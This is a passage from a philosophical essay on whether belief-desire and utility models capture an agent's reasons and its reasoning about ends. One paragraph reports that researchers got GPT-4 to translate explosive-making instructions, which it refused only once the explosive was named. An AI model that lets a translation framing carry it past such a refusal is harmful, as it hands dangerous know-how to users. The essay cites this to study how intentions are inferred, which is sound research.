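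Abel and Ho organise these results using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. They suggest that a reward function is likewise the form of a goal, and that its meaning is a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. For example, adding potentials to the runner's rewards changes their form but not which behaviour is best.

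They also compare a number of "goal languages", including these:

| Goal language | How it states a goal | Abel and Ho's assessment of what it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each step | The baseline |
| First-order logic | A condition that the world must meet | Same as Markov reward |
| Constrained reward | One total to maximise, with limits on others | More |
| Lexicographic reward | Several totals in strict order of priority | More |
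| Satisficing | A level that is good enough | More |
| Temporal logic | A pattern of events over time | More, including patterns that regular expressions describe |
| Reward programs | A program that calculates the reward | More, including goals that extend over time |

Temporal logic, the language used for BDI goals, and Markov rewards can each express things that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues point out that a temporal formula is either true or false of a trajectory. If nothing is random, it can sort policies into good and bad but can't rank three of them as best, middling and worst. Markov rewards can easily express such a ranking.

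Abel and Ho also speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. In one sense this is easy to accept, because any goal that affects what people do will favour some policies over others, and we can write down the ranking. The ranking does not have to be complete. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to suggest that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. A preference relation with gaps could allow for that.

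It is much less clear that a ranking gives the *meaning* of a goal. Abel and Ho describe eating out less and cooking at home more as semantically similar goals, and say that cooking more may be easier to plan for. But one person might cook at home because she loves cooking, and another because he is short of money. Similarly, one visitor might knock for her friend's sake and another for the sake of the house rules. If the people in either pair rank all the available policies the same way, then on this view their goals have the same meaning and differ only in form.

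Abel and Ho could reply that the rankings would differ if we considered enough situations. If the house rules changed, for instance, only one of the visitors would keep knocking. That is true, but we have to know why each visitor knocks before we can extend each ranking to the new situation. Since the reason explains the ranking, the ranking can't replace it.

Another difficulty concerns what the preferences rank. Bowling and colleagues rank policies by the histories they produce, so two policies that always produce the same history must be equally good. Yet they may differ in what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Aristotle would care about this difference, because a soldier who would run away if the battle turned against him isn't brave, even if it never does. Abel and Ho can handle such cases by ranking policies directly, since a policy includes what an agent would do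 in states it never reaches. But then the soldier's preference would no longer be about anything he experiences.

*Three Dogmas* takes the more cautious view that preferences are just another language for describing goals, and that there are probably others. That seems more likely to be right. "She knocks because it is her friend's room" also describes a goal, and it includes something that a ranking of policies leaves out.

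## Checking whether the model gives the agent's reason

Suppose you are in hospital, very bored and recovering from a long illness, and Smith crosses the whole city to visit you again. When you tell him what a good friend he is, he protests that he always tries to do his duty, or what he thinks will be best. You take this for modesty at first, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and is easier to cheer up, not because you are friends.

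Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that we lose much of what is valuable in life if we are motivated by what modern ethical theories call valuable. One of his examples is Smith, who visits a hospital patient out of duty. A real friend might have made exactly the same visits, so a model that matched Smith's choices would match hers too. Their manner might also be the same. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, notes that Stocker thinks neither warmth nor spontaneity makes a visit one for a friend's sake.

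In another of Stocker's examples, you are a patient in a psychiatric hospital and ask when you can leave. The psychiatrist replies, "Very soon." You then learn that he tells patients whatever he thinks will do them good. You might learn to infer what he really thinks from what he says, but the two of you would hardly be having a conversation. Predicting what someone will do, even perfectly, doesn't show that he does it for the reason you thought.

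### Turning a moral theory into a ranking

Philosophers have a recipe for turning a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes, which is what a utility function needs. They call it *consequentialising*, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. James Dreier gave a short statement of the recipe in 1993, which Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes and makes more precise. It goes roughly as follows:

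1. Find the features that make acts wrong according to the theory, such as breaking a promise.
2. Describe outcomes widely enough to include those features, as Sen's comprehensive outcomes do.
3. Rank the outcomes so that, in every choice, the acts that the theory permits have the highest-ranked outcomes.
4. Say that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* considers the view that we ought to obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version of this view ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't. The two theories reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Lying, for example, is wrong on the original theory because God wills us not to lie, and on the consequentialist version because the outcome in which the agent lies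 ranks lower.

In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argued that we can do this to any plausible theory that isn't already consequentialist. Promises show how much freedom the ranking needs. Suppose Abe can prevent five breaches of promise by breaking one promise today. The five might be other people's, or they might be his own later ones. If each breach that counts is worth −1, the totals are:

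| Breaches that count | He breaks it today | He keeps it, and five other people break theirs | He keeps it, and later breaks five of his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Abe's | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Abe's today | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A neutral count tells Abe to break his promise in both cases. Counting only his own breaches isn't enough either, as with the woman's intrusions on her friend, because he should still break it to save himself from five breaches later. Only the last ranking, which is relative to both the agent and the time, tells him to keep it either way. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. (Infinite penalties cause trouble when she isn't certain what she is doing, as they did for utility functions.)

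The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Abe's ranking by his special responsibility for his own promises, which he doesn't have for other people's. That explanation is sensible, but it depends on the responsibility, which Abe could cite as his reason for keeping his promise without ranking any outcomes. He respects promises, in Sylvan's sense, and the ranking records what respecting them requires of him today.

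The recipe has a worse problem with Smith. A wide outcome can include the agent's motive, so we could rank visits made for a friend's sake highest. But if Smith visits you because that outcome ranks highest, he hasn't come for your sake, so he hasn't produced that outcome.

Stocker makes a similar argument about G. E. Moore, who told us to maximise the good and counted personal affection as a great good. Someone who loves for the sake of the good in general might just as well go skiing if that produced as much good. If he seeks the particular good of love, anyone who offered as much of it could replace the person he loves. If he seeks the love of this particular person, he is concerned with her, but it is no longer clear in what sense he is maximising the good.

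### Limits of the recipe

Brown tries to make consequentialising as easy as possible, but still finds three conditions that every consequentialist theory meets and some moral theories don't. The first is agent neutrality, meaning that everyone has the same ranking of outcomes. A bystander who can prevent either Abe's breach or the other five should presumably prevent the five, though Abe should keep his promise. They are choosing between much the same two outcomes, and no single ranking puts those outcomes in the right order for both.

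The second condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. A woman who has promised the same evening to two people may think that she will wrong one of them whatever she does. No ranking can make both choices wrong, even if it is relative to her, because one outcome must rank highest or the two must tie. The third condition, which Brown calls dominance, excludes other patterns of verdicts that no ranking could produce.

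Brown also considers whether a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts as the original is really the same theory. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds a blue copy instead, your house is still red. Brown answers by letting consequentialists define "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning bodies give off. The original theory then counts as consequentialist, because it implies that we ought to maximise something. But on this definition, "because it is good" can't explain why Abe ought to keep his promise. Brown says explicitly that consequentialism, as he understands it, doesn't claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best.

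Portmore also hoped to keep the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, while letting what is best vary from person to person. Mark Schroeder (2006) argues in *Not So Promising After All* that he can't do both. If goodness is relative to a person, "best" works somewhat like "here", which refers to different places depending on who is speaking. When the bystander says that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, she means the best by her own ranking. Abe would have to break his promise to bring about that outcome, and the theory forbids him to, so what she says is false. Dreier and Portmore have replied that goodness relative to a person is connected closely enough to ordinary goodness to preserve the idea. Still, a modeller who says that Abe chose "the better outcome" must explain what "better" means, and it can't mean what it does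 when we say that one broken promise is better than five.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes a ranking that everyone can share, on which we assess states as the agent thinks of them in the first person. Abe and the bystander can then both rank "I break my promise" below "five other people break theirs". They make different choices because only Abe would be breaking a promise of his own. This is an improvement, since Abe's thought is "I promised", not "Abe promised". But on this proposal he is still assessing a state of affairs in which he acts.

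### Reasons to act

Hurley objects to this in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*. On the theories he calls outcome-centred, to want to do something is to want it to be the case that one does it, and a reason to do it is a reason to bring it about that one does it. The example of the woman at her friend's door shows that these two kinds of reason can differ. If she is absent-minded, she might leave a note on the door to remind herself to knock. Her reason for leaving the note is that it will get her to knock, but her reason for knocking is that it is her friend's room.

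Hurley compares this with belief. A nervous pianist might play better if she believed the hall was empty. That gives her a reason to make herself believe it, but no reason to think it is true, and the coughing she can hear is evidence that it is false.

According to Hurley, outcome-centred theories lead us to ask which reasons it would be useful to accept rather than which reasons are good. A consequentialist might well advise Smith to think of you as a friend, because his visits would cheer you up more if he did. Smith would then be treating himself the way Stocker's psychiatrist treats his patients.

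Hurley's distinction is convincing, but it counts against only some belief-desire models. Davidson's formula can represent the woman as simply favouring knocking. The distinction counts more against a utility function that includes her act in the outcome, because that function represents her as preferring a world in which she knocks.

Hurley borrows another example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Suppose your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the right result would be worth 100,000 to you. Your vote is then worth 0.01, so even a short walk in the rain is a good enough reason to stay at home. Anderson points out that altruism might only make you worry about inconveniencing other people by voting. An economist could add a fixed value for the act of voting, and the model would then predict that you vote, but it would still leave out your reason for voting.

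Anderson's own account, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), begins with our attitudes towards people and things. We love some, respect or admire others, and merely use still others. An action is rational if it adequately expresses attitudes it makes sense to have. For the most part, we care about states of affairs only because we care about the people and things in them. A friend who visits you in hospital wants you to feel better because she cares about you. Her visit expresses her affection, but expressing affection needn't be her goal, just as being a brave person needn't be the soldier's.

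This account includes the friend in the agent's reason, while models built only from desires and outcomes leave her out. It also needs a standard for what adequately expresses an attitude, and that standard depends partly on convention. For example, in some households knocking on a friend's door would seem cold.

Many consequentialists find it obvious that there are moral reasons to promote good outcomes, and mysterious that there could be any others. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015), in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, reply by asking why there are reasons to promote good outcomes in the first place. Their argument has the following steps:

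1. A good state of affairs is one that it is fitting to desire.
2. Desiring a state involves being motivated to promote it.
3. There is reason to do whatever it is fitting to be motivated to do.
4. So there is reason to promote good states.
5. But some fitting motives aim simply at doing something, or at not doing it.
6. So, by the third step, there is also reason to do or not do those things, whether or not this promotes anything good.

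Nye and colleagues think moral obligation works in the second way. For an act to be wrong is for it to be fitting to feel obliged not to do it. This feeling is directed at the act, not at a state the act would produce. On this view, Abe's reason to keep his promise is no more mysterious than his reason to relieve somebody's pain.

The fifth step is the most open to challenge. A consequentialist could insist that every motive is a desire for some state, so that Abe desires a world in which he doesn't break his promise. Hurley's distinction makes this hard to believe. Even if the fifth step is true, it doesn't establish which motives to do or avoid acts are fitting, and someone could accept it while holding that we should feel obliged to avoid only acts with bad results. A modeller doesn't have to decide which motives are fitting, but to give Abe's reason, a model needs a way to record that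 he is moved to do or avoid certain acts, separately from the states he wants to promote.

### What a utility function claims

In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes Ruby, who has a motive directed at an act. Ruby doesn't return insults. She wants to behave with dignity, but she also forbears because this is the most natural, comfortable and acceptable way for her to act. She values forbearing in itself because she has made certain limits on her behaviour her own, and she isn't trying to bring about comfort or acceptability. Piper compares her to a swimmer who first swam for her health or to win races, and who now loves swimming.

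Piper argues that anyone who thinks that all rational action maximises utility must either treat the value Ruby sees in forbearing as a utility she is trying to obtain or ignore it. Treating it as a utility would get her intention wrong. If her reason for forbearing isn't that it makes her happy, she doesn't intend to secure her happiness by forbearing.

Piper goes too far in saying that an action's non-instrumental value is meaningless on this view. We can redescribe the outcomes to include Ruby's forbearing and give it a utility of 10. But the number would be the same if she kept quiet because she was afraid of a fight, so Piper is right that the number leaves out what she values in forbearing. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, which includes the chapter, Piper adds that a utility model becomes vacuous when we extend it to every action, though this is no objection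 to using it in market economics.

Economists can reasonably reply that a utility function summarises Ruby's preferences, and that they never meant it to explain why she has them. If so, the function doesn't misdescribe her, because it doesn't represent her as pursuing utility.

Accepting this defence means giving up some popular claims. By Bermúdez's argument, an economist cannot explain Ruby's silence by saying that it maximised her utility, and the fact that a utility function fits her preferences does not show that she was pursuing an outcome. Nobody can use the theory to argue that Abe is irrational if he keeps his promise and lets five other promises be broken, because some utility function summarises his preferences too.

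Buchak reports Bermúdez's objection to trying to get more out of the summary by including only preferences that people both act on and avow. Suppose Ruby says that she would rather answer back, but never does. To decide whether her words or her conduct should count as her preference, she would need a considered preference between the two, which raises the same question.

Consequentialists defend their theory against Stocker in much the same way. They distinguish a standard of rightness from a procedure for making decisions, and say their theory supplies only the standard. A consequentialist can therefore approve of a friend who visits you without a thought for the general good. Stocker answers that such a theory is merely an index of which acts are right, and that we would need another theory to explain why the index works. Woodcock thinks that Stocker hasn't refuted modern ethical theories,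 but that keeping one's motives apart from one's justifications is harder than their defenders admit. Whether or not the defense succeeds, the standard isn't the friend's reason for visiting, because she doesn't act on it.

### Recovering reasons from a causal model

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to work out an agent's reasons from a causal diagram that includes the agent's decision, its utility and various outcomes. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway,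 so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

More formally, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.) This allows for several reasons at once. Suppose a woman gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping her money would be worth 4 if one benefit were guaranteed and 8 if two were. Any two benefits therefore satisfy the condition, while one alone doesn't. Since each of the three belongs to such a pair, she intends them all. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the gift, because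 it makes no difference to any of these sums.

The definition can distinguish Smith from a real friend. Suppose your sister is coming this afternoon and will cheer you up just as much as a visit from either of them. If Smith comes only to cheer you up, he is now indifferent between coming and staying at home, so cheering you up was what he intended. The friend would still rather come, so cheering you up wasn't her whole reason.

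The friend's reason for visiting you is harder to identify. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to her utility. If the friend simply values visiting you, the arrow runs straight from her decision to her utility, with no outcome in between for her to intend. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally. Their definition therefore leaves out ends that are themselves actions.

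A modeller could try to restore the agent's reason by adding an outcome. For the woman at her friend's door, we might add "my friend's privacy is respected" between her decision and her utility. Suppose her friend has told her to come straight in, so that walking in would also respect her privacy. The woman then no longer has a reason to knock, and the definition correctly implies that she had intended to respect her friend's privacy. However, the arrow from knocking to respect is supposed to represent a causal relation, but here knocking constitutes respecting her friend's privacy. We also had to know the woman's reason first to know which outcome to add.

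Ward and colleagues give a second version of the definition for cases in which we don't know the agent's utilities. We fix an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They apply this to a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did.

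But guaranteeing an outcome can also change other things. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, in the hospital case, if you tell your friend that your sister has already cheered you up, your friend may stay at home because she thinks you are tired of visitors. The test would then wrongly imply that she had been coming only to cheer you up.

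## Checking whether the model can reason about ends

A model can represent a friend's reason for visiting you in hospital without showing how she came to have it. People adopt ends, make vague ones more precise and sometimes give them up, and they often seem to do so by thinking. To match an agent's deliberation, a model has to reproduce this thinking, unless the thinking isn't reasoning.

### What Aristotle says we deliberate about

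In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end as settled and works backwards through the steps needed to achieve it until he reaches one he can take himself. If a step is impossible, such as raising money he can't get, he gives up the plan. A BDI agent with a fixed goal and a library of plans reasons in a similar way.

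The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" is closer to "things toward the end". Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980) argues that the phrase covers constitutive as well as causal relations. If Wiggins is right, Aristotle allows us to deliberate about what our ends consist in. Wiggins cites a passage in Book VI where Aristotle connects good deliberation with having a true conception of the end. Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* went further. According to Sylvan, Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because working out what causes what is only theoretical reasoning.

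Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he said we don't deliberate about ends. If deliberating about "things toward the end" included deciding what the end is, the distinction he repeatedly draws between ends and things toward them would disappear. When he investigates happiness, he uses verbs such as "examine", "search for" and "define", never the verb for deliberating. On Cammack's reading, deliberation is only the part of reasoning that deals with what we have the power to do, and nature gives us our ends, but we can still reason about them in other ways. A modeller doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on both readings people reason about ends in ways that the doctor's backward search leaves out.

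A more troublesome objection, from Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008), is that someone considering a maroon tie need not be reconsidering the suit. This is true of the tie, but suppose the research mathematician decides that a proof that explains a result is better than a shorter one that doesn't. She has changed the standard she will apply to her later work, and so has changed what she is trying to do.

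### The diner's salad

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) calls this kind of reasoning *specification*. He distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from finding means to an end. Specification is possible because our ends usually aren't absolute. Someone can want to be honest without having decided whether honesty requires her to volunteer her opinion of a friend's new haircut.

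Sylvan adapts an example from Richardson. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, and sees that the only such dish on the menu is a salad. She thinks it would be quite nice and decides to have it. Sylvan says the diner now wants to eat the salad for its own sake, although she might have ordered it only as a means if it had merely seemed acceptable.

A belief-desire model can easily explain her order. She desires to eat something light and vegetarian, and she has the constitutive belief that eating this salad would be doing so. The model has more difficulty if the original desire goes away. Suppose she wanted a light meal because she was going swimming, and her friend rings to cancel. She may as well change her order to lasagne if she chose the salad only because it fitted the description, but she will still want the salad if she has come to want it for its own sake. So the model must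 allow a new desire to outlast the desire that led to it.

A Humean could say that she also had a standing desire for pleasant food, which the salad satisfies. That may well be true of lunch, but it is less plausible that the mathematician's preference for explanatory proofs is merely an application of a desire she always had.

Richardson himself raises the harder question of why we should think that changing our ends through deliberation is rational. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he argues that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends. One natural test of a specification is whether it fits the person's other ends. If the mathematician also wants to teach, she has some reason to count clarity as part of good mathematics. To apply this test, a model would need a way to compare whole sets of ends, as well as links from means to ends.

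### Millgram's three routes

Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), describes three ways of revising ends by reasoning. One is to learn what the objects of our desires really are, which may show that they are incompatible. Suppose the mathematician wants to do mathematics well and to owe nothing to anybody else's work, then learns that doing mathematics well involves building on other people's results. An instrumentalist can say that she has two desires and now believes she can't satisfy both. But someone who has to choose between a film and a concert can reasonably go on wanting both. Millgram thinks reason sometimes requires us to revise our desires, not just accept that one will go unsatisfied.

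Millgram also thinks that we can find out what is desirable in itself by attending to pleasure. Suppose a student learns to play a slow movement only for an exam and finds that she loves it. An instrumentalist might say that she always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, but this would misidentify her end, as it did for the woman who dances. Another reply is that the pleasure caused a new desire without any reasoning, but the student seems to treat her pleasure as evidence. If she found out that somebody had given her a drug that made everything delightful, she would stop taking her enjoyment as a sign that the movement was worth playing. Millgram later defended a general form of reasoning called practical induction, which Buckareff's review of his book describes as the practical counterpart of theoretical induction.

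Love and friendship are the remaining route to new ends. A man who finds birds dull might go birdwatching just to keep a friend company. If his friend is too ill to go and he still wants to know whether the ospreys have returned, company no longer explains his interest. His new end isn't arbitrary either, because part of caring about a friend is taking seriously what the friend cares about.

Millgram concludes that belief-desire psychology is an expression of instrumentalism and must be accepted or rejected along with it. This seems too strong. Davidson's formula specifies what causes an action, but it doesn't limit how the agent came by the attitude behind it. A model could explain each action by a desire and a belief, and use some other process to revise the desires. Millgram's cases count against models that allow a new desire only when it helps to satisfy an old one.

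### Williams on deliberating from existing motives

Bernard Williams offered a way to accept many of these cases while still starting from what a person already wants. In "Internal and External Reasons" (included in Millgram's collection *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, 2001), Williams argues that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could motivate her to do it. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things among these motives. Deliberation includes fitting several projects into the time available, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. It also includes imagination, since picturing something vividly can create a desire or remove one.

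Williams could therefore accept the diner's reasoning, and probably the birdwatcher's, because the birdwatcher began by caring about his friend. He would reject only reasoning that produced a new motive without drawing on any existing one.

Williams's account keeps the belief-desire structure at the start of deliberation but not throughout it. A man who imagines life in the army and finds that he no longer wants to enlist hasn't combined a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. To represent him, a model needs a further procedure for revising desires. Williams doesn't supply one, and he thinks that rational deliberation has no sharp boundary. Sylvan lists him with Kolnai among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, so his view isn't much help to a strict instrumentalist.

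Korsgaard made a related criticism in 1986. If we haven't said in advance what deliberation can achieve, a Kantian could claim that sound deliberation leads everyone to the moral law, whatever motives they start with. Williams's condition would then exclude nothing the Kantian wants to keep. An instrumentalist needs a separate argument that reasoning can't lead everyone to the moral law in this way.

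### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz stays much closer to ordinary reasoning about means. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. He calls settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. She chooses surgery, and later pursues it for its own sake.

Schmidtz argues that even if Kate chose surgery as a means, she need not pursue it as one, because our reasons for choosing an end can differ from our reasons for pursuing it. For example, someone might cultivate a love of writing because it will help her get a university job, and still want to write after she retires.

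If Kate operated on people only for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige. But if she chose surgery in order to settle on a career, she stops pursuing that goal once she has settled on one, and that is when surgery becomes her end. She can still value having a career without pursuing it, much as Schmidtz values his parked car but would need to pursue it only if the brake failed and it rolled down the hill.

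Schmidtz extends this into a circle. We settle on careers, partners and causes to have something to live for, which helps us to survive, and surviving allows us to pursue those ends. Schmidtz argues that our starting points can be like launching pads, which a rocket leaves behind, whereas Williams thought that any chain of reasons must end in one that "holds itself up". For example, an instinct for survival may start the process and later become something we have reason to want.

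Schmidtz considers the objection that the wish for something to live for never goes away, so Kate might still be operating on people to satisfy it. He answers that this wish can be satisfied too, and that someone whose life is already full should turn down another project, however worthwhile. A simpler reply is that Kate might be like the woman who would stop dancing if it became dull. She might give up surgery if it no longer gave her anything to live for, even if that was never her purpose in operating.

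This reply preserves the belief-desire structure better than the instrumentalist's other replies. As a teenager, Kate wants a career and believes that surgery would give her one. As an adult, she wants to do surgery well and believes that a particular spot is the right place to cut. A program modelling her would have to delete the goal of settling on a career at some point between these times, while keeping the goal that served it. A programmer could write such a rule, but it would be harder to model how she becomes devoted to surgery. Schmidtz describes this as partly habit and growing into a commitment, not a simple act of will.

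Schmidtz's argument also leaves open whether the ends are worth having. He says he has shown how final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends in themselves. Kate compares careers by asking how much each would give her to live for. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it would never give her a sense of competence. This is a good reason not to devote her life to the guitar, but it concerns what the devotion would do for her, not whether the guitar is worth her devotion. Hurley's nervous pianist had a similar reason to make herself believe that the hall was empty, and that reason was not evidence that it was. But the two kinds of reason can coincide. Schmidtz thinks Kate's work will feel important partly because other people depend on her, and their needs are also a reason to do the work.

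### A logic of wishes and wants

Most planning programs take their goals as given. Thomason (2010) argues in *Desires and Defaults* that people don't plan this way. Someone planning a long holiday may start with a list of places to visit, find that the travel would cost too much, and drop some of them. Thomason designed a logic in which a program can infer desires from other information and set them aside when they conflict.

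The logic treats both beliefs and desires as *defaults*, or rules that hold unless something defeats them. A *wish* is an initial desire, and a *want* is a wish that survives as a practical goal. One of his examples is a hiker who thinks it is going to rain:

| If | Then | Type of default |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | I'll get wet | Belief |
| It rains | I'd like not to get wet | Desire |
| I get wet | I'd like to change into dry clothes | Desire |
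| I change into dry clothes | I'll have to go home, which means two more hours of walking | Belief |
| (always) | I'd like not to walk for two more hours | Desire |

The first two defaults conflict, and the belief takes priority, since otherwise the hiker would conclude that he will stay dry just because he wants to. Getting wet then gives him a new desire for dry clothes. The new desire conflicts with his desire to avoid the walk, so the logic produces two consistent sets of conclusions, which Thomason calls *extensions*. In one the hiker goes home and changes, and in the other he stays wet and avoids the walk. Thomason leaves the choice between them to something like a utility function.

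Wishful thinking is possible even when beliefs take priority over desires. Suppose a woman wants decaf coffee and knows that she can have it only if the café has some. If nothing contradicts her wish, it follows in the logic that the café has some. Thomason therefore adds a planning stage, which accepts a goal only if it follows from the agent's beliefs together with the steps of a plan.

This is an advance on programs that include no account of how they adopt goals. But the hiker who decides to stay wet still dislikes it. His wish was overridden this time, and the same default will apply the next time it rains. Giving up an end would mean removing the default, and adopting one would mean adding a default. Thomason acknowledges that his logic has no way to infer new defaults, and remarks that we often seem to feel desires rather than conclude that we have them. The logic also can't express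 standing desires, which apply at every future time, such as that of the woman at her friend's door, who wants to respect her friend's privacy whenever the question arises.

Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, give a rule for deriving new desires. If an agent wants to do something that requires a resource, it also wants the resource. A traveller who wants to brush his teeth tonight and has forgotten his toothpaste will want toothpaste, and will see an opportunity when he passes a chemist's. Their account also links a desire to overcome an obstacle to the desire that made it an obstacle, so the first lapses if the second does. This works for errands, but it would make Kate lose interest in surgery as soon as she had settled on a career. Wassel and Thomason say that their account may not fit the choice of a career or a life partner.

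They also describe a dieter who wants cheesecake as much as he wants to keep to his diet. A low-calorie dessert would be a sensible compromise, but their logic allows him only the cheesecake or the diet, because he had no prior desire for the other dessert. This gap is serious because reconciling ends often involves finding an option like the low-calorie dessert.

### Uncertainty about one's own utility function

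A utility function can't change its own numbers, but an agent can be uncertain which function is hers. Suppose a student can take up the piano or painting, and doesn't know which would suit her. She considers two hypotheses about what each activity is worth to her:

| Hypothesis | Piano | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 10 | 4 |
| H₂ | 2 | 8 |

She thinks the hypotheses equally likely, so each activity has an expected utility of 6. She then takes a trial piano lesson, which she has an 80 per cent chance of enjoying if H₁ is true and a 20 per cent chance if H₂ is true. She enjoys it. By Bayes' rule,

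P(H₁ given enjoyment) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The piano is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and painting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so she takes up the piano. Only her probabilities have changed, not the numbers in the table. On this model, she has discovered what she valued all along, although an observer might say that she has acquired a new end.

Discovering an end and changing one can call for opposite choices. If she hadn't enjoyed the lesson, she would have chosen painting, with an expected utility of 7.2. Before the lesson, she could therefore expect 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 7.8, compared with 6 if she chose without it, so the lesson is worth taking. Now suppose that H₂ is true, she knows it, and somebody offers her a course that will make her love the piano and give up painting. By her present utilities, the course would replace an activity worth 8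 with one worth 2. She should refuse, even though she would be delighted with the result afterwards.

The model of discovery suits some cases well. If Millgram is right that pleasure can show us what is desirable, the student who came to love the slow movement learned something, and her enjoyment counts as evidence in the model. But the modeller has to list the possible ends in advance. If the student had given H₁ a probability of 0, no number of enjoyable lessons would have raised it.

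The model suits Kate less well. Schmidtz says that we know only so much about ourselves, and that at the beginning there is only so much to know. If Kate has no settled preference between careers until she commits herself to one, neither hypothesis is true yet, so there is nothing for her to discover. A modeller could add a probability that H₂ will turn into H₁ over time. The model would then track changes in her tastes, but it would represent them as events that happen to her, not as conclusions she reaches. On Schmidtz's approach, if she also values having something to live for, and surgery would give her more of it than anything she now enjoys, she may have good reason to become someone who loves surgery.

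### Machines that respond to reasons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a related design for AI systems, in which a machine is uncertain about *our* objectives and tries to learn them. It would have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let us switch it off. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, consider this better than giving machines fixed objectives, but think Russell should have gone further. Russell himself recognises that people sometimes want things that aren't worth pursuing. Wright and Sparks argue that a machine should respond to *normative reasons*, the considerations that really count in favour of adopting an end, and that a machine which efficiently satisfies pointless human wishes isn't truly intelligent.

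Wright and Sparks agree with Russell that uncertainty is essential, but they find its role in his account ad hoc. They say their approach would explain why a machine needs to be uncertain about our ends and what kind of uncertainty it needs. They aim to move AI research away from purely instrumental ideas of rationality, and they look for research directions in other fields that have made a similar move. They don't argue that machines should be autonomous in Kant's sense, which they think may never be possible.

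A designer could write the proposal as a belief-desire model by giving the machine one fixed desire, to do whatever there is most reason to do, and treating H₁ and H₂ as hypotheses about what is worth doing. The machine would then reason about ends entirely by revising its beliefs. This would keep the form of the model, but the designer would still have to say what counts as evidence. The student's enjoyment of her lesson had a definite probability under each hypothesis. It is much harder to say what observation would make it more likely that respecting someone's privacy is worth doing for its own sake.

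## Checking activities that have no fixed finishing point

A student who takes up the piano adopts an end that requires playing on many evenings over many years and has no fixed finishing point. Belief-desire models usually describe what an agent wants and believes at each moment. Several philosophers doubt that a series of such descriptions can represent an end that somebody pursues over time.

### The man at the pump

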